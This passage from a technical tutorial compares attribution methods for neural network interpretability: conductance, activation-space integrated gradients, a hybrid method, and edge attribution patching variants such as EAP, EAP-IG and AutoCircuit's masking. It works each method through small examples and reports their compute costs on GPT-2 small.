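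For example, suppose two hidden units are $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and the output is $h_1 h_2$. If both inputs equal $t$ as $t$ rises from 0 to 1, then $h_1 = 2t$ and $h_2 = t$, so the output's partial derivative is $t$ with respect to $h_1$ and $2t$ with respect to $h_2$.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
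| Total conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Conductance also gives sensible values in simple cases. If the output is a weighted sum of the units, each unit's conductance is its weight times its change in activation. A unit's conductance is zero if the output never depends on it or if the inputs never change its activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues claimed that conductance is a natural measure with these properties, not that it is the only one.

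A filter's conductance in an image network is the sum of the conductances of its neurons at all positions. The table's individual entries show which pixels the filter's credit comes from. In the Inception network, one filter with high conductance on several images responded to glare, and another responded to red regions.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* extends this to patches of an image, so it can show which units carry the credit for one of two traffic lights in a photograph, for example. At each step along the path, the method moves only the patch's pixels one step further and records how much each unit's activation changes. It multiplies that change by the output's derivative with respect to that unit's activation, then sums the products over all steps to get the unit's share of the patch's credit.

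### The curve that a layer traces

Computing conductance directly from its definition takes many backward passes, because it requires the slope of every unit with respect to every input, and each pass gives the slopes of only one quantity. For a layer of 4,096 units and 50 steps along the path, this takes about 200,000 backward passes per image. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operations to their software, found that the calculation scaled poorly, and limited one experiment to 100 images.

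Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the total conductance does not require these slopes. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which input $i$ moves along the path, $d\gamma_i/dt$. Since it is constant, it can go inside the integral. So can the sum over inputs, and the output's slope in unit $j$ is the same in every term of that sum:

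$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\right)dt .$$

By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which the unit's own activation changes as the input moves. Therefore

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\frac{d}{dt}\,h_j(\gamma(t))\,dt .$$

Conductance is a path method applied to the hidden layer. As the input moves in a straight line, the layer's activations trace a curve from $h'$ to $h$, and conductance integrates the slopes of $G$ along that curve. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) also treats credit for an intermediate layer as a curve integral, but allows any curve between the two inputs.

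The formula leads directly to an algorithm, which Shrikumar and colleagues called neuron integrated gradients. Divide the line from $x'$ to $x$ into $n$ equal steps and let $h^{(k)}$ be the layer's activations after step $k$. Then

$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h^{(k)}\bigr)\,\bigl(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\bigr).$$

At each step, we run the network on the blended input, run one backward pass, and multiply each unit's slope by the change in its activation since the previous step. The time required is proportional to $n$. A backward pass computes the slope for every unit on its way to the input, so the same $n$ passes give the conductance of every unit in the network.

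In a test on a handwritten-digit network, Shrikumar and colleagues' method took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. DeepLIFT, which has no integral to approximate, took about 15 seconds. They noted that their method processed each image's steps as a separate batch, and that better batching would reduce its times.

### Moving the activations themselves

In the other approach, we ignore how the layer depends on the input and treat its activations as the variables. The credit for unit $j$ is then

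$$A_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h' + t(h - h')\bigr)\,dt .$$

This is activation-space integrated gradients. It applies the diagonal formula to $G$, so it gives the layer's true Aumann–Shapley value. It depends only on $G$ and the two end points, not on what the earlier layers do between them.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to score features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to approximate a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions. Each weight is the activation of one feature. The approximation error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and Marks and colleagues kept it as an additional unit. Without this unit, the features would not fully determine the rest of the computation,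 and their credits could not add up to the change in output.

The units of the layer have to move together for the integral to give the Aumann–Shapley value. If only unit $j$ moves while the others stay at their actual values, the integral equals the effect of ablating unit $j$ alone, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Marks and colleagues introduced their formula as an approximation to that single-unit effect. But they also processed units in parallel where none depended on another, so the units of a layer move together and receive Aumann–Shapley credit. For the redundant pair in $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, with both activations at 1, moving both units together gives each a credit of $\tfrac12$, while moving only one gives it 0.

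In a language model, each block adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, so information can bypass any single block. If we move only one block's activations and leave the running total at its actual value, the credits add up to the effect of ablating that block. This sum can differ from the sum of the block's conductance credits, which equals the part of the total change that flows through the block.

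The main drawback of activation-space IG is the amount of computation it needs. Two layers cannot share passes, because if we set the later layer's activations directly, changes in the earlier layer can no longer reach the output through it. Each stage of the network therefore needs its own passes. Pythia-70M has 13 such stages, one for the word embeddings and two for each of its six layers. Within a layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel and share one stage, and the running total is the other. With the 10 steps that Marks and colleagues used, activation-space IG takes 130 forward and backward passes, compared with 10 for conductance, and the ratio is higher for deeper models.

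### Average slope times total change

The third method follows the input's path, as conductance does, but averages the slopes before multiplying by the unit's total change:

$$H_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\bigl(h(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,dt .$$

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced this combination for scoring edges in language models. The version for units takes its slopes from the curve but its change in activation from the straight line. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare the three formulas and call this one's path integral "misspecified" because it ignores variation in the size of the unit's steps. They consider conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

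We can work out the size of the error exactly. Let $t$ be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Conductance is the mean of a product, namely the output's slope times the unit's rate of change, whereas the hybrid is the product of their means. The difference is therefore a covariance:

$$C_j - H_j = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j},\, \frac{dh_j}{dt}\right).$$

The hybrid equals conductance if the unit's activation changes at a constant rate, or if the output's slope with respect to the unit is constant. It is smaller than conductance if the activation changes fastest where the slope is highest. This can happen even in a layer with a single unit. Let $h = x^2$ and $G = h^2$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, and the other two methods give the unit a credit of 1. The output's average slope with respect to the unit is $\int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac23$,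 so the hybrid gives the unit a credit of $\tfrac23$.

An older measure, internal influence, leaves out the change in activation. Leino, Sen and colleagues defined it in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) as the average of a unit's slope over a chosen distribution of inputs. The distribution can be a single image, all images of cats, or the blends between a baseline and an image. In the last case, the influence of unit $j$ is the integral in the hybrid formula without the factor in front.

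Dhamdhere and colleagues objected that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If $h = -x$ and the output is $h$, then raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the unit's influence is $+1$. Shrikumar and colleagues added that the measure ignores the scale of a unit's activations. For instance, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the unit's influence.

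These are good reasons not to use internal influence to divide up an output. But Leino and colleagues wanted to use it to find units that push a network towards one answer across many images, such as "sports car" rather than "convertible". For that purpose, it makes sense to measure how the output would respond if the unit's activation increased, and $+1$ is then the correct value in the example.

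### The three methods on one function

All three methods agree if the layer's activations move in a straight line at constant speed when the input does. The weighted sums in a network's first layer move this way before the nonlinearity is applied. The simplest case in which the methods disagree has one input and two units. Let $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x^2$ and $F = h_1 h_2$, with $x$ rising from 0 to 1. Both activations and the output also rise from 0 to 1.

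For conductance, $h_1 = t$ and $h_2 = t^2$ along the path. The slope in each unit is the other unit's activation, so

$$C_1 = \int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 1\,dt = \tfrac13, \qquad C_2 = \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac23 .$$

For activation-space IG, both activations equal $t$ along the straight line, so each unit gets $\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12$. The hybrid integrates the slopes from the first calculation and multiplies by each unit's total change of 1, which gives $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13$ and $\int_0^1 t\,dt = \tfrac12$.

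| Method | Credit to $h_1$ | Credit to $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Activation-space IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hybrid | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Ablation Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The hybrid leaves a sixth of the output unassigned. The other two methods each divide the whole output, but they treat different things as its factors. Conductance follows the output back to the input, where it is $x \cdot x \cdot x$. Two of those three factors pass through $h_2$, so $h_2$ gets two thirds. Activation-space IG treats the output as a product of two activations that both rise from 0 to 1, so each unit gets half. The ablation game also depends only on how the output varies with the two activations, and here it gives the same split.

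If we plot $h_2$ against $h_1$, conductance follows the layer's path, the parabola $h_2 = h_1^2$, while activation-space IG follows the diagonal. The area between the two paths is $\tfrac16$, which equals the credit that shifts from one unit to the other. For a general function $G$ of two units, Green's theorem gives the shifted credit as the area between the paths, weighted at each point by the interaction $\partial^2 G / \partial h_1 \partial h_2$. If $G$ is a sum of separate functions of the two units, this interaction is zero and every path gives the same credits.

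If we replace $h_2 = x^2$ with $h_2 = x$ and leave everything else the same, the conductance of $h_2$ falls from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$. Every ablation still gives the same result, because $G$ and the activations at both ends of the path do not change. Experiments that only set the hidden activations and observe the output therefore cannot determine a unit's conductance.

Conductance has the advantage of using only states that the network reaches on some blended input. No value of $x$ produces the midpoint of the diagonal, where both activations are $\tfrac12$. However, ablation also uses unreachable states, since no value of $x$ produces $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. Avoiding such states is therefore not clearly an advantage if the aim is to predict the results of ablation.

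### A curve that doubles back

In that example, both activations rose steadily. But even when the input moves in one direction, a hidden activation can rise and then fall. Let $h_1 = 4x(1 - x)$, $h_2 = x$ and $F = h_1 h_2$, with $x$ again going from 0 to 1. The first activation rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then returns to 0. The output is 0 at both ends. The conductances are

$$C_1 = \int_0^1 t\,(4 - 8t)\,dt = -\tfrac23, \qquad C_2 = \int_0^1 4t(1 - t)\,dt = \tfrac23 .$$

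The first unit gains $\tfrac16$ while it rises, because $h_2$ is still small, and loses $\tfrac56$ while it falls, because $h_2$ is then large.

Both units have an ablation Shapley value of zero because no ablation changes the output. The actual and baseline values of $h_1$ are both 0, so the product is 0 whether or not either unit is ablated. Activation-space IG also gives both units zero, because $h_1$ stays at 0 along the straight line. The hybrid gives 0 to $h_1$ but $\tfrac23$ to $h_2$, so its credits sum to $\tfrac23$ although the output has not changed.

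This is a strong reason not to read conductance as credit for ablation. If we multiply $h_1$ by a constant, both conductances scale by that constant, but every ablation still has zero effect. Ranking units by the size of their conductance could therefore put a unit first even though removing it has no effect. The example does not show how often this happens in trained networks, and conductance could still predict ablation effects well on average.

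It also places conductance outside the theorems that support integrated gradients. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out that the path through a hidden layer need not be monotone, and gives an example of the consequences. The function is the product $x_1 x_2$, and the path raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1, then raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1, and finally lowers $x_2$ back to 0. This gives $x_1$ a credit of $1$ and $x_2$ a credit of $-1$. The product never falls as either variable rises, so the negative credit violates non-decreasing positivity. As a rule for dividing $G$ among hidden units, conductance can violate the same condition, even though the integrated gradients of the inputs satisfy it.

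Conductance can be defended on the grounds that it was meant to measure the flow of the inputs' attribution through a unit, as Dhamdhere and colleagues described it, and not the effect of ablating the unit. In the example, the input $x$ gets a total credit of 0, which consists of $-\tfrac23$ through $h_1$ and $+\tfrac23$ through $h_2$. The same split appears in an investor's accounts if $h_1$ is the number of shares held, $h_2$ is their price and $F$ is the value of the holding. The investor buys while the price is low, sells while it is high, and ends with no shares. The holding is worth zero at the start and at the end, so comparing only those two values would miss the $\tfrac23$ that rising prices added over the period and the $\tfrac23$ that trading took out.

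This defence depends on accepting the blended inputs along the path. The investor really made those trades, but the network ran only on the final input, and we constructed the blends. Integrated gradients for inputs use the same blends, however, so anyone who accepts that method has little reason to object to them here. If we accept them, conductance is the right tool for explaining how an input got its credit. It uses one path for all layers, so its credits are consistent from layer to layer. Activation-space IG lacks this consistency because it moves each layer along a separate path. But activation-space IG is better for estimating how much the output depends on a unit being at its actual value rather than its baseline, because it gives no credit to a unit that hasn't changed.

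### Step counts and integration error

For all three methods, the number of steps in the finite sum affects the answer. We can calculate the error for the simple function $h_1 h_2$, with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$. The table compares two versions of the sum for conductance. One takes the slope at the end of each step, as Shrikumar and colleagues did, and the other averages the slopes at the beginning and end of each step.

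| Steps | End slopes: $h_1$, $h_2$ | Sum | Averaged slopes: $h_1$, $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.500, 0.500 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.440, 0.760 | 1.20 | 0.340, 0.660 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.385, 0.715 | 1.10 | 0.335, 0.665 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.338, 0.672 | 1.01 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1 |

With end slopes, the sum exceeds the true total by exactly $1/n$, so ten steps leave an error of 10 per cent. Averaging the slopes at the start and end of each step is much more accurate and requires only one more gradient, at the baseline.

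Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check that the credits approximately add up to the change in output, and to use more steps if they do not. However, credits can add up and still be wrong. With a single step, the averaged version gives credits of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, which add up perfectly, instead of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. It is therefore safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the individual credits change. Checking the sum is of little use for the hybrid, since its credits need not add up however many steps we take.

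Activation-space IG also depends on where it samples the slopes along the path. With ten steps, the formula of Marks and colleagues averages slopes at points that include the baseline state but not the actual one, and that of Arora and colleagues does the reverse. In the example, the first formula gives each unit 0.45 and the second gives 0.55. The correct value is 0.5, which sampling at the midpoints of the steps would give exactly.

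Real networks are harder to integrate than this function because units such as $\max(0, z)$ make the slopes jump. When a jump falls inside a step, the sum uses the wrong slope for part of that step, and the error can be as large as the jump times the distance the unit moves in the step. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for inputs, which usually keeps the error within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. Arora and colleagues consider the integration slow and imprecise. They prefer RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass.

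A more accurate integral does not necessarily predict ablation better. In their digit network, Shrikumar and colleagues ablated the 10% of a layer's neurons that differed most from baseline and compared the effect with those neurons' total conductance. The average discrepancy was 457.9 with 10 integration steps and 458.5 with 100 in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 and 255.7 in the second. Almost none of the discrepancy came from numerical integration error, so more steps could not have removed it.

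Work on language models uses far fewer steps than Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps for their edge scores and settled on 5, after finding that any number above 2 produced about equally good circuits. They suggested two possible reasons: choosing a circuit may not require accurate scores, and the two prompts in a pair probably produce similar activations, whereas a photograph is very different from a black image.

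The second explanation would also make the choice between the three methods less important. Suppose that $x$ goes from 1 to 1.1 instead of from 0 to 1, with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$ as before. Conductance gives the units 0.1103 and 0.2207, activation-space IG gives 0.1105 and 0.2205, and the hybrid gives 0.1103 and 0.2205. For smooth functions, the credits shrink in proportion to the distance between baseline and input, but the differences between the methods shrink with the cube of that distance. The three methods therefore give nearly the same credits when the baseline is close to the input, although changing a name in a prompt may be too large a step for this to apply.

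## Extending path integrals to circuit edges

The units of one hidden layer form a complete cut across the network, so it is clear what their credits should sum to. Researchers looking for circuits, however, want to score connections in every layer at once. The value a late connection carries depends on earlier connections, so it is less clear what raising them all together means or what their credits should sum to.

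### A transformer as a graph

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every attention head and feed-forward block reads the running total kept for each word of the prompt and adds its own output to it. The input of component $v$ is therefore a sum of earlier outputs,

$$r_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u ,$$

where the first output in the sum is the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's words. Each term in the sum is one edge. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorized view of the network, because it gives every component a direct connection to all earlier ones.

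Since the input is a sum, we can patch the edge from $u$ to $v$ by adding $z'_u - z_u$ to the input of $v$ only, where $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt. This changes only $v$ and the components that depend on it. Patching $u$ itself would change the input of everything downstream, which is the same as patching all of its outgoing edges, as the post *how to do patching fast* points out.

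The number of edges in GPT-2 small follows from its layout. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and then one feed-forward block. Each head takes three inputs from the running total. The query and key determine which words it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. With the layers numbered $\ell = 0, \dots, 11$, the heads of layer $\ell$ have 36 inputs in total, and each input has $1 + 13\ell$ sources.

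| Destination | Edges |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value inputs of the heads | 31,320 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 1,014 |
| Final output | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 |

Credit could be divided even more finely by scoring whole paths from input to output. But Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and this graph has more than $10^{22}$.

### One gradient for all edges

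Patching the edges one at a time takes 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects from a single gradient. Let $M$ be the metric of interest, such as the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one, and let $L = -M$ be the loss. Patching the edge changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean prompt $s$ gives

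$$L(\text{edge patched}) - L(s) \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ while the model runs on the clean prompt. It counts only effects that pass through $v$, not those that go through other components reading the same running total. A positive score means patching the edge should raise the loss, so the edge helps with the task.

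Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* proposed treating the model as locally linear in its activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this approximation to every edge of the graph. The method needs one forward pass on each prompt to get $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and one backward pass to get the gradients.

One backward pass is enough because all edges into $v$ share the same gradient. GPT-2 small has only 445 component inputs (432 for the heads, 12 for the feed-forward blocks and one for the output) and 157 sources. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is a dot product between an input's vector and a source's vector, summed over the positions in the prompt.

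### When the gradient is flat

A Taylor estimate extrapolates from the slope at the clean input, so it can be inaccurate when the slope changes between the clean and corrupted inputs. Suppose a single edge carries all the evidence for one of two answers. The right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by 6 on the clean prompt and by 0 on the corrupted one. If the metric is the probability of the right answer, patching the edge lowers it from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. The slope of the probability at the clean input is $p(1-p) \approx 0.0025$, so EAP predicts a drop of only $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$. It misses 97 per cent of the effect because the probability has saturated at the clean input.

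With some losses, the estimate is exactly zero for every edge. One such loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's distribution over next words is from the clean model's. It is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues used other metrics for this reason, although KL divergence works for any task.

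Averaging the slope along the path from corrupted to clean solves both problems, but the estimate depends on which points are sampled. The estimates for the probability example are as follows.

| Where we take the slope | Estimated loss of probability |
|---|---|
| Clean end only (EAP) | 0.015 |
| Five equally spaced points, the last at the clean end | 0.349 |
| Midpoints of five equal steps | 0.498 |
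| Average of the two ends | 0.757 |
| True effect of patching | 0.498 |

Hanna and colleagues' software uses the second kind of point. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints instead, which reduces the error for $T$ steps from order $1/T$ to order $1/T^2$ without computing any extra gradients.

With only one edge, the path is fixed and the methods differ only in which points they sample. When there are several edges, we also have to choose which ones move together, and each choice defines a different game.

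### Masks and the edge game

Give every edge $e = (u, v)$ a mask value $m_e$ between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (clean), and let the input of $v$ be

$$r_v = \sum_{u} \bigl[m_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - m_{uv})\, z'_u\bigr].$$

The corrupted outputs $z'_u$ are stored numbers, but $u$ computes $z_u$ during the current run, from an input that may already be partly corrupted. The model behaves as it does on the clean prompt if all masks are 1, and as it does on the corrupted prompt if all are 0.

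With masks restricted to 0 and 1, this is the intervention that Hanna and colleagues use to test whether a circuit is faithful. The value of a set of edges in the edge game is the metric $M$ when exactly those masks are 1. Intermediate masks extend this game to a function on the whole box, so we can apply the diagonal formula to it. The Aumann–Shapley value of edge $e$ is

$$A_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial m_e}(t, \dots, t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \bigl(z_u(t) - z'_u\bigr)\cdot \nabla_v M(t)\,dt ,$$

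where $z_u(t)$ and $\nabla_v M(t)$ are the output of $u$ and the gradient at the input of $v$ when all masks equal $t$. The second form comes from differentiating the masked sum. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the credits of all edges in the graph add up to the difference in $M$ between the clean and corrupted prompts.

A graph with three edges is enough to compare the methods. Let the embeddings be a single number $x$, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. One hidden component $H$ reads $x$ and outputs its square. The final output reads both $x$ and the output of $H$, and the metric is the square of their sum. On the clean prompt, $M = (1 + 1)^2 = 4$, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the masks on $x \to H$, $H \to \text{output}$ and $x \to \text{output}$, then

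$$M = (c + a^2 b)^2 .$$

Setting all masks to $t$ after differentiating gives the three credits:

$$A_a = \int_0^1 4(t^3 + t^5)\,dt = \tfrac53, \qquad A_b = \int_0^1 2(t^3 + t^5)\,dt = \tfrac56, \qquad A_c = \int_0^1 2(t + t^3)\,dt = \tfrac32 .$$

They sum to 4. The first two edges are in series, and they share the credit for what flows through $H$ instead of each receiving all of it.

The integrated formula in *SAGE* (2024) moves only one edge's activation from clean to corrupted. Taken literally, this requires a separate integral for every edge, and, as with units, each integral equals the effect of patching that edge alone. In the example, patching any one edge lowers $M$ from 4 to 1, so the three effects sum to 9.

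The same distinction arises outside language models. *FlyHack* (2026) scored the 604 connections of a visual model whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. It moved all the connections from baseline to actual value together, which it noted differs from integrating 604 separate one-connection paths. Its ground truth was the effect of replacing one connection at a time, so even an exact integral could disagree with it. Numerical error was small. With 20 midpoint steps and mean activations as replacements, the sum of the credits differed from the total it should equal by a median of about 0.6 per cent of the clean output.

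### Blending the input

EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, moves the network's input. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the sequences of embeddings for the clean and corrupted prompts. The score of edge $(u, v)$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\bigl(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\bigr).$$

We run the model on each blended prompt, computing all activations from the blend, and take the gradient at the input of $v$. We then multiply the average of these gradients by the full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$. With $m = 1$, the only blend is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. With five steps, the method needs five forward and five backward passes, plus one forward pass on the corrupted prompt. KL divergence can be used as the metric because its gradient is generally nonzero on the blends.

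The 445 edges that leave the embeddings are a special case, because blending the embeddings is the same as setting these edges' masks to $t$ while keeping every other mask at 1. Their scores are therefore the Aumann–Shapley values of a smaller game in which only these edges can be corrupted, and they add up to the whole change in $M$. In the example, the two edges from $x$ get $\tfrac73$ and $\tfrac53$, which sum to 4.

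For the other 32,046 edges, the score is the previous section's average slope times total change, which has no such guarantee. The two edges into the final output form a complete cut, so everything that affects $M$ passes through them. EAP-IG gives each of them $\tfrac53$, which sums to $\tfrac{10}{3}$ instead of 4. The missing $\tfrac23$ is again the covariance between the slope and the rate of change. The output of $H$ rises as $t^2$, so it changes fastest where the slope is highest.

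Replacing the total change with the rate of change at each step gives a version of conductance for edges. It assigns $\tfrac73$ to $H \to \text{output}$, which restores the sum of 4 at the output. It also assigns $\tfrac73$ to $x \to H$, so the same amount enters $H$ as leaves it. Like a current, edge conductance has the same total, 4, across any complete cut of the network. But edge conductance is still not the value of the edge game. Its sum over all three edges is $\tfrac{19}{3}$, because the credit flowing through $H$ is counted on both $x \to H$ and $H \to \text{output}$.

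*EAP-GP* departs further from the diagonal by replacing the straight path with an adaptive one, to avoid regions where the gradient has saturated. Making the path depend on the function also loses linearity, since the path for the sum of two metrics need not be the path for either one. EAP and EAP-IG remain the usual baselines, and *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares both with a method that needs no corrupted prompts.

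### Interpolating activations one stage at a time

Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations themselves. In Hanna and colleagues' account of the method for edges, the score of $(u, v)$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\bigl(s \,\big|\, z_u \text{ set to } z'_u + \tfrac{k}{m}(z_u - z'_u)\bigr).$$

The model runs on the clean prompt with the output of $u$ set partway between its corrupted and clean values. The gradient is again taken at the input of $v$, but in this altered run. As with units, each stage of the network needs its own passes.

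GPT-2 small has 25 stages in this graph (the embeddings, 12 layers of heads and 12 feed-forward blocks), so five steps require 125 forward and 125 backward passes. Mueller and colleagues give the compute required as $O(Z)$ for blended inputs and $O(Z \cdot L)$ for interpolated activations, where $Z$ is the number of steps and $L$ the number of layers.

In terms of masks, each stage raises the masks on all edges leaving its components and keeps the others at 1. The stage's scores are therefore the exact Aumann–Shapley value of the game in which only those outgoing edges can be corrupted, and they add up to the effect of patching all the stage's components together. In the example, the embeddings' two edges again receive $\tfrac73$ and $\tfrac53$, and $H \to \text{output}$ receives 3, which is exactly the effect of patching $H$.

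The drawback is that the totals belong to different games. Adding the scores from all stages gives 7 for a change of 4, because the value flowing through $H$ appears in two stages. This is not a problem when we compare edges within a stage, but circuit searches usually rank edges from all stages in a single list, and no common total makes a score of 3 in one stage comparable with $\tfrac73$ in another.

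### Raising every mask at once

The software library AutoCircuit, which Miller and colleagues released with their work on faithfulness, contains a further variant that their paper does not discuss. Hanna and colleagues found it by reading the code, and described it by the formula

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\bigl(s \,\big|\, \text{every } z_n \text{ set to } z'_n + \tfrac{k}{m}(z_n - z'_n)\bigr),$$

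where $n$ ranges over all components except the final output. At every step, each component passes on a mixture of its current and corrupted outputs. Hanna and colleagues objected that an exact calculation should interpolate only independent components in parallel. The objection is sound if the aim is to integrate over one component's output while the rest of the network stays clean. In the edge game, however, the simultaneous movement of all edges is the definition of the value, so this variant has the right path.

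The formula keeps the factor $z'_u - z_u$ outside the sum, as a fixed difference between the corrupted and clean outputs, but in the code this difference changes from step to step, as it does in the integral for $A_e$. According to AutoCircuit's *How it Works*, each mask interpolates between an edge's value in the current forward pass and its patched value, so the gradient with respect to the mask contains the difference between those two values.

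In the example, the fixed difference gives $H \to \text{output}$ a credit of $\tfrac32$ instead of the correct $\tfrac56$. Halfway along the path, $H$ has an input of $\tfrac12$ and an output of only $\tfrac14$, but the formula multiplies the slope by the full difference of 1. The two edges from $x$ get the same credit either way because the embeddings do not depend on any mask. The error affects only edges that start at later components, which make up nearly all of the edges in GPT-2 small.

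AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* code sets every mask to $k/N$ for $k = 0, \dots, N$ and sums the gradients. Its masks run in the opposite direction, with 0 for clean and 1 for corrupted, but it differentiates the negative of the answer margin, so the two sign changes cancel. It does not divide the sum by the number of gradients, which rescales all scores equally. The gradient at mask 0 alone is exactly the EAP score, since the derivative of $z_u + \alpha(z'_u - z_u)$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $z'_u - z_u$.

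The one real discrepancy is that the code's numerical integration gives its $N + 1$ points equal weight, while the trapezoidal rule would give the two end points half weight. Equal weighting pulls every credit towards the average of its two end slopes, by an amount that differs between edges. The effect is noticeable in the example with $N = 5$, after dividing by the number of points.

| Edge | Equal weights, as in the code | Half weight at the ends | Exact |
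|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to H$ | 2.14 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| $H \to \text{output}$ | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| $x \to \text{output}$ | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| Sum | 4.82 | 4.18 | 4.00 |

The error disappears as $N$ grows, so the all-at-once code converges to the exact Aumann–Shapley value of the edge game. The other methods generally do not converge to this value. The all-at-once code uses about as much compute as EAP-IG, with $N + 1$ forward and backward passes plus a forward pass on the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues nevertheless found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits on five of six tasks.

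### Averaging the two ends

The cheapest alternative to plain EAP uses only the clean prompt $s$ and the corrupted prompt $s'$:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot \tfrac12\bigl[\nabla_v L(s) + \nabla_v L(s')\bigr].$$

It takes two forward and two backward passes, and computes each gradient at the input of $v$ in an ordinary, unblended run. Hanna and colleagues found it a hard baseline to beat, and *SAGE* adopted it to save computation. It is a one-step trapezoidal estimate of the EAP-IG integral. With KL divergence, the clean gradient is zero, so the score depends entirely on the corrupted run.

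*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) suggests another way to understand the average. The clean gradient estimates the effect of removing one edge from the intact model, and the corrupted gradient estimates the effect of restoring one edge to the fully corrupted model. As with the AND and OR gates, each effect reveals edges that the other misses. If there were only two players, averaging the two effects would give exactly the Shapley value, which averages a player's contribution when added first and when added last. With thousands of edges, almost every position in a random order falls between first and last, and the method samples none of these intermediate positions.

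The restoration half also belongs to a different game, because it inserts $u$'s value from the clean prompt even though every input to $u$ is now corrupted. In the edge game, switching on one edge out of a later component does nothing when that component's inputs are all corrupted, because the component can only output its corrupted value. The edge's mask gradient at the corrupted end is therefore zero. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem in tests of whole circuits, where restoring clean activations to a corrupted run lets information from the clean prompt bypass the circuit's edges.

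The full set of scores for the three-edge graph shows how much they depend on the choice of game. For methods that use steps, the scores are given in the limit of many steps. The pass counts are for GPT-2 small with five steps.

| Method | Forward, backward passes | $x \to H$ | $H \to \text{output}$ | $x \to \text{output}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge alone | over 32,000, none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
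| EAP | 2, 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Average of the two ends | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 6, 5 | 7/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 | 17/3 |
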